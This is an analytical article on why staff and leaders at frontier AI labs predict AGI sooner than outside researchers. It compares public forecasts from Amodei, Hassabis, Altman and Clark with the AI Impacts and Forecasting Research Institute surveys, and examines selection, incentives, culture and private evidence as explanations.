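# Why staff at frontier AI labs expect AGI soon: selection, incentives, workplace culture and private evidence

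## What lab insiders predict, and what the predictions mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work. Researchers' predictions of when it will arrive differ partly by employer. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. Their leaders and many of their staff expect AGI within a few years. Most AI researchers who answer surveys expect comparable events later, often by a decade or more.

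An insider is a current employee or leader of a frontier lab. Leaders give dates for AGI on stage, in newspapers and in company documents, to audiences that include investors and governments. A chief executive's forecast is weak evidence of what the lab's engineers think. Ordinary staff seldom publish a date, so the evidence about their views comes from surveys, interviews and the jobs they take or leave.

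### Timelines and medians

A timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI, or another stated level of AI, will arrive. The forecast is usually a spread of probability over many years, and the single date people quote from it is the median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. Someone whose median is 2030 thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then, and may also give a 20% chance that it arrives after 2050. A group's median is the middle answer. If five people answer 2028, 2029, 2032, 2045 and 2070, the group's median is 2032, even though their answers span 42 years.

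The predicted date also depends on the milestone. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a 2025 conversation between Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who were then its researchers. Erdil's median estimate for when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years was about 35 years away, while Barnett's was 10 to 15. For growth of 30% a year, Barnett's median was about 20 years away, because he was only 70 to 80% sure that such growth would follow even from an affordable system as good as people at everything.

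A short calculation explains that shift. Let F(t) be the probability that the system exists by year t, and q the probability that it then produces 30% growth. Ignoring any delay between the two, the probability of such growth by year t is q × F(t), which reaches one half when F(t) = 0.5/q. If q is 0.75, F(t) must reach two thirds. Barnett's median date for explosive growth is therefore the year by which he is 67% confident that the system exists. That date can consistently be years later than his median date for the system itself.

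Barnett also guessed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was about as far ahead of him as he was ahead of Erdil. He added that he was not sure what Amodei's forecast meant.

### What the words refer to

Amodei prefers to avoid the term AGI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote instead about "powerful AI". He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work through a computer as a remote employee would, can complete tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and can run as millions of copies. It has no body, though it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. It would still face physical limits, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). A prediction of when powerful AI will arrive therefore doesn't predict when diseases will be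 cured or when the economy will grow quickly.

AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, who recently went from running Google DeepMind to being its chair, has a more demanding definition. He wants a system with all the cognitive capabilities people have, including the creativity of the best scientists and artists, as Kahn reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026). He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which Kanchwala mentioned in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Roughly, a system that knew only the physics available to Einstein would have to arrive at his theories.

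The World Economic Forum's council on AGI uses the loosest definition of the term, a system that performs tasks needing human-like cognition "in a range of digital settings". Benjamin Larsen, who leads the council's work, acknowledged on the Forum's podcast that some systems already do this to some extent.

An "automated AI researcher" is narrower than any of these because it covers only one occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes it as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend). A "research intern" is a less capable version that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

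High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is at the other extreme. AI Impacts, which surveys machine-learning researchers, uses the term for the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including fitting a boiler and looking after a toddler. A lab could have an excellent automated researcher for years before HLMI arrived. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047, while OpenAI executives name March 2028 for an automated researcher. Some of the gap between insiders and everyone else comes from comparing dates for different milestones like these.

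### The dates that leaders have given

The main public forecasts of 2025 and 2026 differ in the event, in the date and in whether the speaker attached a probability.

| Forecaster | When stated | Event | Date given | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | A model that does everything a person can, at a Nobel laureate's level, across many fields | 2026 or 2027 | None |
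| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | The same | Not far off 2026–27; a few years at the outside | None |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | An AI successor built with no human involvement | 2027; end of 2028 | About 30%; about 60% |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | None |
| OpenAI | October 2025, again in 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | December 2026 | What people expect AI to do will have "totally changed" | End of 2027 | None |
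| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | A system with all human cognitive capabilities | End of the decade | 50% |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | The same | Two to three years | None |

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the most usable forecast of the set, which The Decoder reported in May 2026. He put the chance that AI will build the next model without people involved at 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, and the probability rises evenly through 2028, his median falls around the end of August 2028. If 2027 ends without the event, his figures imply a 43% chance that it happens in the following twelve months (0.30 divided by the remaining 0.70).

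OpenAI has kept its target date of March 2028 but changed its description of what it expects by then. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said on a livestream in the autumn of 2025 that he expected intern-level systems by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028, as The Information reported. In June 2026 he and Altman, the chief executive, wrote more cautiously that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a considerable part of the research together with OpenAI's own staff, according to a summary by the Chinese outlet 新智元 (*奥特曼押注2028*, 2026). In September OpenAI returned to the stronger phrase, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also declared the intern goal met, on its own measurements, but disclosed in the same document that over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.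 An outside reader could fairly describe such agents as either interns or very good tools.

Altman's personal forecasts are harder to pin to a date. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, he expected systems that work out novel insights to arrive in 2026 and thought robots that do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. He has also said, in Kahn's paraphrase, that AI is already beginning to slip past AGI towards "superintelligence", AI smarter than all humans combined. On 1 December 2026 he told a conference of Amazon's cloud customers that progress would accelerate again in 2027 and that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He named no year for AGI, so nobody could judge the statement right or wrong in 2028.

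Hassabis has changed his forecast the most. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By April 2026 he called AGI within five years very likely, and in June he said three to five years, give or take one; both statements appear in a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In October he told the Wall Street Journal's magazine that he expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer" (Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* carries the interview). Counting from the month of each statement, the near end of his window came forward by about two years between December and October, from late 2030 to late 2028. Most of the change was at the far end, which came forward by about six years,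 from late 2035 to late 2029.

Journalists give different reasons why Hassabis changed his prediction. Tom's Guide credits progress in agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, while 澎湃新闻 points partly to results at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That motive is respectable, but it means his public statements serve a purpose besides reporting his beliefs.

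Late in 2026 the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI talked more about limits than about dates. On 25 November Amodei conceded that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successors, might need a limit, and that letting Anthropic's model Claude do this alone would not be safe, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain” à l’IA* (2026). Clark had given a similar event a 60% chance. In an essay five days later, OpenAI proposed limiting how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people and requiring developers to demonstrate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, according to the summary in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI says it had already paused training of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

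A lab leader's date assumes that the labs keep going at full speed, though the leader seldom says so. Leaders partly control whether that happens. OpenAI's March 2028 date is best read as a target, so it is somewhat better evidence of what the company is trying to do than of how likely it is to succeed.

### Amodei and Hassabis at Davos

In January 2026 Amodei and Hassabis appeared together at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, asked each whether he stood by what he had said the year before. Both said they broadly did, and they continued to disagree with each other.

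According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei based his forecast on a feedback loop in which models become good at coding and AI research, and the lab uses them to build the next model sooner. He cited engineers at Anthropic who no longer write code and only edit what the model writes. He thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most, maybe all, of a software engineer's work from start to finish. Some parts of the loop, including chip manufacture and training time, would be harder to speed up, so he could imagine the whole process taking a few years, but he found it hard to see how it could take longer.

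Kahn's report of what Amodei told a Davos audience is blunter. In his account, AI would do all software developers' work within a year and Nobel-level science in multiple fields within two. The hedges in the joint session, "might" and "maybe all", matter because without them the predictions sound more certain than they were.

Hassabis kept his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He agreed that AI was progressing quickly in coding and mathematics, but said these fields might mislead because a machine can check its own output there, whereas a chemist has to make a compound and test it. He also thought that finding the right question or theory was much harder than solving an existing problem, that one or two ingredients might be missing, and that nobody yet knew whether the loop could close without a human in it. Elsewhere at Davos, Kahn reported, he called current systems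 "nowhere near" AGI and listed gaps such as continuous learning and long-term memory. He also put AGI five to ten years away, which is hard to reconcile with a 50% chance by the end of 2030, because that chance puts his median at or before the start of the five-to-ten-year range.

Part of this gap comes from different definitions, since a system could do Nobel-level work in many fields and still fail a standard that requires "all". But even with a shared definition, the two men would have disagreed about how AI will progress. Amodei treats automated coding as the start of a process that leads to the other abilities, while Hassabis doubted that success in fields with checkable answers would carry over to fields where checking requires a slow experiment.

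Amodei and Hassabis each ran a lab that trains frontier models, and could see systems and internal results before the public did. If that private evidence clearly showed when AGI would arrive, their predictions in January should have been closer together. The evidence may have been ambiguous, or each may have seen mainly his own lab's results. By October Hassabis had moved towards Amodei's dates. Private evidence could explain that shift, but so could public progress during the year, equally well.

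Amodei and Hassabis also differed by only a few years, and both expected AGI much sooner than the typical survey respondent. People who have worked inside a lab can disagree much more widely. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had left Meta two months earlier, told the same Davos gathering that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, would never reach human-level intelligence.

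### Four explanations

Four factors could explain why people in the labs, as a group, name earlier dates. The first is selection, because people who already expected AGI soon are more likely to apply to a lab, join it and stay. The second is incentives. Early dates help a lab raise money, recruit and win attention, which rewards people for stating them and perhaps for coming to believe them. The third is shared culture, since colleagues who work together pull one another's forecasts towards a common view. The fourth is private evidence. Staff see unreleased models and internal results before outsiders do, and what they see may justify an earlier date.

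All four explanations can apply to the same person. An engineer may have expected AGI by 2030 before she applied, may own shares that rise with the company's prospects, may eat lunch every day with colleagues who predict it for 2028, and may have watched an unreleased model finish a week of her work overnight.

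## How insiders' forecasts compare with those of similar researchers elsewhere

All four explanations assume that people in frontier labs expect AGI earlier than comparable people outside them. Lab leaders clearly do, but it is much less certain that ordinary staff do. Most of the survey evidence comes from the AI Impacts surveys and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, neither of which reports frontier-lab staff's dates for AGI separately.

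### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab gives a median date of 2030 for AGI and a university professor gives 2045. The 15-year gap is evidence about their workplaces only if both people answered the same question, about the same event, at about the same time, and work in the same field at similar seniority. A difference in wording, timing or sample can by itself shift a date by a decade or more.

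The wording of the question has the largest measured effect on forecasts. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and the median answer was 2042. When it asked when machines could automate every occupation, the median was 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. HLMI covers every task, and an occupation is a set of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, but they are 56 years apart. AI Impacts says it doesn't know why the difference is so large. Comparing a lab employee's HLMI date with an outsider's date for automating all occupations would therefore show a large gap even if both people gave the same answers to both questions.

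The date of a forecast matters nearly as much. The median HLMI date in these surveys moved from 2059 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two. A gap between a chief executive's 2026 statement and a 2023 survey may therefore reflect the difference in dates as well as the difference between the groups.

Seniority and field are harder to hold constant. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of earlier work that the people who answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations, and that both traits were associated with earlier HLMI dates. If lab staff are younger than professors, part of the gap between their forecasts is a difference between age groups. Older surveys also found that researchers who specialise in AGI named earlier dates than other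 AI researchers.

Survey forecasts can vary widely with the choice of respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey in which people it loosely describes as junior AI professionals forecast AI's progress during 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Their median was 12 years earlier than the one AI Impacts obtained at roughly the same time for an event with the same name. Three-quarters of them also gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Epoch AI calls this combination of early dates and concern about risk fairly common in the AI safety community. A 2030 median therefore doesn't show that someone works at a lab, since a survey can find many people with similar dates by recruiting in communities where such forecasts are common.

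Even a perfectly matched comparison would only measure the gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts. It could not show whether staff held their views before they joined, or whether the lab gave them reasons or rewards for changing their minds.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed researchers who publish at top AI venues. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the round fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the 2023 results in a peer-reviewed journal.

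The median forecast for HLMI was 2061 in 2016 and 2042 in the latest round, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. Individual forecasts vary widely. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2023 the median researcher gave HLMI a 25% chance by the early 2030s, while some respondents expected it within a few years and others in hundreds of years. Some researchers at the early end of that range agree with Amodei.

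The 2023 respondents also answered a question much closer to what the labs now predict. They gave a median 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Clark gives a 60% chance that AI will build its own successor without people by the end of 2028, which is at least as hard and five years sooner. But the two forecasts were made about two and a half years apart, and the 5% figure conflicts with the survey's own HLMI result. HLMI would include an AI researcher's tasks, so it cannot plausibly have a 25% chance by the early 2030s if an automated researcher has only a 5% chance by 2033. The survey's median dates for particular jobs seem to be much later than its median date for all tasks at once, wherever the respondents work.

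The surveys are poorly suited to studying lab staff because of how they sample researchers. For the latest round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (a 10% response rate) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less in the six venues. Portfolio reports a single HLMI median for the whole sample, with no separate response rate or HLMI date for company researchers. The company researchers in the sample are also those whose employers still let them publish, and they may not resemble colleagues who work on unreleased models.

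The shortage of lab staff probably distorts the overall median only a little. Even if frontier-lab researchers were 10% of the field, the survey reached none of them, and all of them expected HLMI earlier than the median outsider, adding them would move the median no further than the 44th percentile of the existing answers (0.40 divided by 0.90). A survey like this can therefore describe the field reasonably well and still be almost useless for measuring the gap between lab staff and their peers.

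Other biases push in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites AI Impacts' own concern that selection may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Because nine out of ten invited researchers did not respond, nobody can say which bias is larger.

### How the Forecasting Research Institute built its panel

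The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closer to a fair comparison. The institute asks people in companies, universities and think tanks the same questions in the same month, with written rules for how each question will resolve. It launched the panel in June 2025, and Murphy and colleagues reported the first three monthly surveys that November.

The survey team wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they recruited from lists. They chose computer scientists from the most-cited researchers in AI, with separate places for people earlier in their careers, and from researchers with top-rated papers at two major conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. They found industry staff through contributions to frontier models or jobs at heavily funded AI companies, economists through citations, an existing expert panel and conference attendance,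 and policy staff through the institutions that lead the debate on AI. Respondents could also recommend colleagues, which led to 172 more invitations.

339 experts completed at least one of the three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also asked 60 superforecasters, people whose predictions in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate, and about 1,400 members of the public.

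The experts receive $2,000 for a full year's participation, or about $167 a survey, and can win prizes for accuracy. The prizes depend on a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The best-known example, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A panellist who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she says 60% to sound bold.

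A chief executive speaking at Davos faces no such penalty. The rule works less well on distant questions, because a prize for being right about 2040 gives forecasters little incentive in 2025. LEAP settles some of its questions by asking its own panel later, which creates another problem.

People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes risks from advanced AI seriously, were 14% of the people invited and 28% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues corrected for uneven response rates with raking, a standard polling technique that adjusts the weight on each answer until the sample matches the invited group on chosen traits. They used age, experience, education, gender, continent, effective altruism and employment at a top AI lab, and also gave the four professions equal weight. The typical forecast changed little, and the largest shift in any expert median was 0.38 of a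 standard deviation.

### Lab leaders against the panel

The median LEAP expert expects much slower progress than the leaders of the labs do. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, said that a prediction on X that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030 was about right. The LEAP panel's median forecast was that the number of white-collar jobs in the United States would grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, which is below the 6.8% implied by the recent trend but far from mass unemployment.

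Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly compare the leaders' statements with LEAP's questions. For instance, Anthropic's prediction of systems with the intellect of Nobel laureates by 2027 may or may not imply that AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040.

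One of the comparisons with lab leaders was faulty. Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes Pulitzer-quality novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but not transformative. They originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

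But the question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. Suppose two forecasters both answer 23% for the rapid scenario. The first is sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. The second sees a 23% chance that every panellist will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. The first therefore gives the rapid scenario almost no chance of being the panel's verdict, despite giving the same answer as the second. The predicted share equals the scenario's probability only if the whole panel would agree about what had happened.

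After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its wording. It now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. One of the paper's authors had defended the design, arguing that predicting the panel's later verdict lets the institute score and pay for forecasts on a question that has no official answer. That is a reasonable purpose, but the 23% is still not the probability of the rapid scenario.

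Critics also objected to the content of the slow scenario, the slowest option available, in which AI handles about half of freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. The same author replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less could still choose "slow", and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. I find the critics more persuasive, because the lowest answer looks like the present to some experts and a great leap to others, so the question doesn't measure one thing. Even without this question, the forecast about jobs shows a gap between the panel and the leaders in the same direction.

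### Why industry looked like everyone else

In LEAP's subgroup results, Murphy and colleagues found that industry respondents' forecasts barely differed from those of the computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. This seems to undercut the idea that working in AI makes people expect faster progress.

The researchers compared four groups on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly means more or less AI progress. Comparing each pair of groups on each forecast gave 408 comparisons, of which 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% threshold. The researchers called this similar to what chance would produce and said it raises questions about the popular belief that employees of AI companies are more optimistic.

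Industry staff and computer scientists are the best-matched groups available. Both answered the same questions in the same months, and they have similar standing in research. The median industry respondent has 9,100 citations and the median computer scientist 7,100, although citation data exist for only 59% of the industry group. LEAP therefore had a fair chance of finding any large gap between companies and universities in general.

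The count of 32 differences is weaker evidence that the groups agree than it seems. If the groups were identical, a 5% threshold would flag about 20 of the 408 comparisons by chance. If the comparisons were also independent, 32 would be about two and a half standard deviations too many. But the same people answered all the questions, and many of the forecasts are different percentiles of a single question, so the comparisons are not independent and the excess may be due to chance. Only half of the comparisons involve the industry group, and the overall count doesn't show which pairs of groups produced the 32 differences.

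A bigger problem is that the industry group is broader than the frontier labs, which dilutes any difference specific to them. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chip company. The other 56 include staff of smaller model developers and of well-funded AI firms that may never have trained a frontier model.

Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents work at frontier labs, so a large gap between lab employees and computer scientists could be hard to detect in the industry group as a whole. Suppose that in random pairs of one lab employee and one computer scientist, the lab employee predicts faster progress 70% of the time, when we would expect 50% if the two groups held the same views. That would be a large gap, since experts lead the general public in only about 58% of pairs, averaged over LEAP's questions. If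 the other 56 industry respondents think just as computer scientists do, the industry group as a whole leads in about 55% of pairs, because (20 × 70 + 56 × 50) / 76 is about 55. With 76 people in each group, the kind of test that Murphy and colleagues used would detect a lead that small only about one time in five. They acknowledge that their subgroup comparisons have less statistical power.

If everyone answered, comparing the 20 directly with the computer scientists would detect a 70-to-30 gap nearly four times in five. The institute has published results broken down only by the four professions, but it holds the data for this finer comparison, which would help answer this question more than another year of surveying the industry group as a whole.

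A comparison of insiders with similar researchers elsewhere would still have to account for the people who didn't reply. Staff of top AI labs, defined as the ten labs behind the 20 models with the most training compute, were 18% of the people LEAP invited but 8% of those who answered, which implies that they responded at about 40% of the rate of everyone else. Counting participants by the list from which the institute first recruited them shows the same pattern.

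| How the institute first recruited them | Invited | Took part | Share who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Reweighting raised the share of top-lab staff from 8% to 16%, so each lab employee who answered counted a little more than twice as much as another respondent. This works if the staff who answered think like those who didn't, but they may not. An engineer who expects AGI in two years might see little point in a monthly questionnaire that pays $167, and an engineer who thinks her employer exaggerates might be afraid to say so even in a survey. These would bias the result in opposite directions. Murphy and colleagues ran their significance tests on unweighted data, so the reweighting did not affect the comparison between groups.

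LEAP shows that an expert's profession is a poor guide to their forecasts. On the questions that let panellists express uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts. A quarter of the panel gave AI at least an 81% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. One panellist called the rapid scenario "unhinged", while another saw a wide consensus that AI was evolving rapidly.

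Researchers at frontier labs in particular may differ from their peers elsewhere. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical than lab researchers about explosive growth.

### The panel's dates for AGI in 2026

LEAP's first three surveys didn't ask for an AGI date, but the eighth did. It ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

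The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. They also gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

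The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Without that assumption the median is later, for the same reason that Barnett's two dates differ. It falls when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), which is around 2057 if that chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. The chance by 2039 drops to about 20%. Both figures are rough because they combine medians from different people's answers.

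| Who answered | When asked | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2022 | HLMI | 2059 |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Automation of every occupation | 2098 |
| Mostly junior AI professionals, in the survey Epoch AI analysed | For forecasts of 2025 | HLMI | 2030 |
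| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |

In this table, the AI Impacts respondents expected HLMI eight years earlier than LEAP's experts expected AGI, even though HLMI includes physical work and is therefore harder to achieve. The AI Impacts survey was also answered more than a year before LEAP's. LEAP's panel includes economists and policy specialists, and its question depended on the panel itself agreeing that AGI had arrived, both of which could make its forecast later. So an eight-year gap can appear even between two groups of outsiders.

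Three months after Hassabis repeated his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, LEAP's median expert gave a date about 20 years later than his for a system that, unlike his AGI, would not need the creativity of the best scientists. Definitions can't explain this gap, because the outsiders gave a later date for an easier milestone. Ordinary variation between surveys can probably explain some of it, but 20 years is a lot to explain that way.

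The institute's summary divides the answers between experts, superforecasters and the public, and gives no separate AGI date for the industry group or the frontier labs. Superforecasters' dates were close to the experts', which is slight evidence against the idea that the experts are out of touch. Superforecasters expected AI to reach a nearer milestone, completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, by 2028, while the median expert expected it by 2030.

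Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, on which credit cards score 7 and electricity 8. Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their forecasts by less than a point.

### A paper that both sides signed

In September 2026 more than 20 researchers signed a joint paper on the pace of AI progress. They included Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited academics in the field. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) that some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028.

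That date is close to OpenAI's target for an automated researcher, and people who don't work at a frontier lab endorsed the document that contains it, so belief in near dates isn't limited to lab employees. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, the sceptic at Davos, but these three equally senior outsiders disagree with one another more than Amodei and Hassabis did at Davos.

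The paper can't show how common such agreement is, because its authors chose to sign it. A professor who expected AGI in 2060 or a lab scientist who thought the extrapolations were wrong would have had little reason to join them. Signing also commits a person to little, since someone can accept that some tentative extrapolations point to 2028 and still have a median forecast ten years later.

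## Self-selection of researchers who already expected rapid progress

The researchers who signed the September paper chose to sign it, and lab employees choose where they work. Because of this self-selection, employees of a lab can share a belief that working there did not cause.

### The argument and an example

According to the self-selection argument, researchers disagree about when AGI will arrive partly for reasons other than expertise. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* gives two such reasons, general optimism and a person's understanding of the history of technology. The argument also assumes that researchers who expect AGI soon are more likely to apply to a lab, be hired and stay. If both claims hold, lab staff as a group will expect AGI sooner than other researchers do, even if working at a lab doesn't change their views.

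Suppose 1,000 researchers have all seen the same evidence, and 200 of them expect AGI within ten years. Suppose also that 20% of those 200 join labs, but only 2% of the other 800 do.

| | Expect AGI within ten years | Do not | Total | Share who expect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join a lab | 40 | 16 | 56 | 71% |
| Stay outside | 160 | 784 | 944 | 17% |
| Everyone | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

In the example, a large majority of researchers at the labs expect AGI within ten years, compared with about one in six at universities, even though nobody has private evidence or has changed their mind.

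Among all researchers, the odds of expecting AGI within ten years are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Those who expect it join the labs at ten times the rate of the others, so the odds inside the labs are 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, or a share of 71%. If they joined at only three times the rate, the share would be 43%.

A tenfold difference can build up from smaller ones, because a person has to pass several stages to become an established employee. If early believers are twice as likely as others to apply, twice as likely to end up with the job once they apply, and two and a half times as likely to still be there some years later, the combined ratio is ten. Each stage could look like a mild preference to the people involved in it.

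The example also shows why the majority inside the labs should not by itself persuade an outsider. Every researcher in it saw the same evidence, so the labs' 71% contains no more information about AGI than the field's 20%. An outsider who knew the joining rates could divide the labs' odds by ten and recover the 20%. In practice, nobody has measured those rates.

### An older set of predictions

The best-known attempt to find this effect in data is more than ten years old. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, had collected decades of public predictions of human-level AI. AI Impacts sorted the forecasters into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else.

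AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that, for predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, reported that about 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. If the groups did not differ, that share would be about half.

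These figures come from only 13 statements by AGI researchers since 2000 and 16 by other AI researchers, spread over at least 12 years and each in the speaker's own words. Grace acknowledged that the colleague who sorted people into groups probably already knew some of their predictions. None of the AGI researchers worked at OpenAI, which did not yet exist.

AI Impacts used the gap to put a rough ceiling on the size of the selection bias. Other things besides selection could also make AGI researchers' dates too early, such as the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take. AI Impacts saw few reasons to expect effects in the opposite direction. If all the effects make the dates earlier, selection could account for at most the whole gap, about two decades.

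It also argued that most of the bias must be among the AGI researchers, because the group they left behind was much larger. In the worked example, likewise, the labs end up 51 percentage points above the field as a whole, and the outsiders only three points below it.

The 18-year gap is an upper limit on the effect of selection and other biases only if nothing makes AGI researchers' forecasts later, and AI Impacts conceded that expertise "could go either way". If working on AGI taught people how hard it is and added ten years to their forecasts, selection and the other biases would have to make those forecasts 28 years earlier to produce the 18-year gap.

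AI Impacts also acknowledged that expertise could explain the gap, because people closest to the work may see progress before others hear of it. Grace considered whether the spread of dates could show which explanation was right. If AGI researchers underestimated how long their own projects would take, their dates might look like other researchers' dates with every wait shortened by the same proportion. If selection explained the gap, their dates would look like the early end of the other researchers' dates. Expertise might produce a narrower range of dates, or dates that nobody else gave. She concluded that all three explanations would lead to similar graphs and roughly fitted the data.

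MIRI collected predictions that people had chosen to make publicly, and Grace noted that these people gave earlier dates than those reached by more random surveys. For the later survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues instead invited researchers based on where they had published. This removed one layer of self-selection, though the invited researchers still chose whether to answer.

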